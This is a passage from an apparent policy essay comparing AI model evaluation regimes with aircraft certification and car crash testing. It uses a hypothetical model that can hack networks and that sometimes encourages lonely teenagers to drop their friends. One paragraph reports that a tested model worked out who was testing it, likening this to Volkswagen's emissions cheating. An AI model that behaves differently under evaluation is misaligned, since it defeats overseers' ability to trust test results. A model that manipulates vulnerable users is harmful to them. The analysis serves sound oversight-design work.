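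The two cases differ in several ways. Illinois's auditors will be outside firms, so they should be somewhat more independent than Boeing's own employees were. But the FAA was delegating parts of a job it had done for decades, under detailed standards and with the power to refuse a certificate. No American agency has that job for AI, and a government that has never done the work will find it harder to notice when others do it badly. An airliner's design also stays largely fixed after certification, whereas a developer may update a model many times a year. Finally, investigators could recover the flight recorders and trace both crashes to MCAS, but a victim of hacking may never find out which model the attacker used.

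### Crash tests with published ratings

In car safety, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs the government's crash tests on cars it buys from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. New cars carry their star ratings on the window sticker, where customers can see them. A poor rating doesn't stop a sale, but the agency has separate powers to order a recall of defective cars.

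The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private tester, works alongside the government's crash-testing program. Its money comes from car insurers, who pay when people are hurt and so want accurate results. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits an obstacle. Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury, earned one of its top two grades, and manufacturers redesigned later cars. A second tester with a different source of money had revealed a weakness that the government's tests didn't cover. Companies that insure businesses against cyberattacks have a similar interest in knowing what foundation models can do, and could pay for tests without asking a developer for anything.

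Crash ratings work because a car's buyer is likely to be in it when it crashes. The main victims of a model that can hack are people other than its buyer. A published rating that ranked it first for breaking into networks would warn defenders, but some customers would read it as a recommendation. Ratings work much better for harms to consumers, since a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, like one choosing a car, wants to keep the child safe.

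Cars and models also differ in when they need testing. The agency can test a car after it goes on sale because few people will crash in the first week, and the manufacturer can recall the cars if they prove unsafe. An attacker can use a new model on the day it is released, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This supports testing for hacking capabilities before release and for slower harms soon afterwards.

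A crash test also subjects every car to the same impact, and a bumper can't detect that it is being tested, but software can. In 2015 the US government accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Official tests had missed this for years, and outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model could do something similar without being programmed to, since UK AISI has already tested one that worked out who was testing it. A rating for models would therefore need evidence from real use as well as from the laboratory.

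### One model with two dangers

A hypothetical Model Q, made by a large American developer, takes over a well-defended practice network in 4 of 10 attempts when its safeguards are off. In about 2% of long conversations with teenagers who say they are lonely, it also encourages them to drop their friends. The developer knows about the hacking but has never looked for the problem with teenagers.

UK AISI would very likely find the cyber danger if the developer sent it the model in time. It could then warn British network defenders and publish the result, but the developer would decide whether to delay the release. A security tester would probably never test how the model talks with lonely teenagers.

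In Europe, a developer that had signed the code of practice would itself have to assess the hacking, and the AI Office could demand the assessment, run its own test and order restrictions. The code mentions risks to children and mental health among those to consider, so the developer might find the second problem too. The office could order a remedy under Article 93 only if the risk was serious enough to count as systemic across the Union. A 2% rate might qualify if millions of teenagers used Model Q, but the office would first have to learn of the problem.

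An Illinois auditor would read the developer's cyber results and check whether the company had done what its framework promised, which could expose a company that ignored its own findings. The possible harm to teenagers falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so the auditor could give the company a clean report without examining it. SB 813 doesn't limit its verification organisations to catastrophes, so a developer could hire one to study how Model Q treats young users, but only if it had thought of the problem. If a family later sued, the audit could help the company or, if it had been careless, the family.

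A research centre would probably give the most thorough account of the hacking, and the NSA's director could use it to decide whether Model Q was a covered model. Nobody in that process would examine the danger involving the teenagers. An embedded evaluator could find either danger, perhaps months before anyone else, but only if the evaluator's contract covered that danger. The contract would also determine whether anyone outside the company learned of the findings.

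| Arrangement | Cyber: found? | Published? | Who could act? | Teenagers: found? | Published? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Very likely, with access | Usually | The developer | Unlikely | No | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Likely | No duty | The Commission | Possibly | No duty | The Commission, if systemic |
| Illinois audit | Only through the developer's tests | Redacted | The attorney general, for violations | No | No | Nobody |
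| California audit | If the developer hires someone to look | No duty | The developer; a court after harm | If the developer hires someone to look | No duty | The developer; a court after harm |
| Research centre | Very likely, with access | Probably not | Federal agencies, within a voluntary review | No | No | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluator | Likely | Depends on the contract | The developer | If the contract covers it | Depends on the contract | The developer |

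Most of these arrangements miss Model Q's second danger, although it is much easier to find than the first. A tester who ran 100 simulated conversations would have about an 87% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and 1,000 would produce around 20 examples. The test requires no security clearance or practice network, and the model's safeguards can stay on. A consumer agency could run it on the day of release with an ordinary account, just as the crash testers buy their cars from a dealer.
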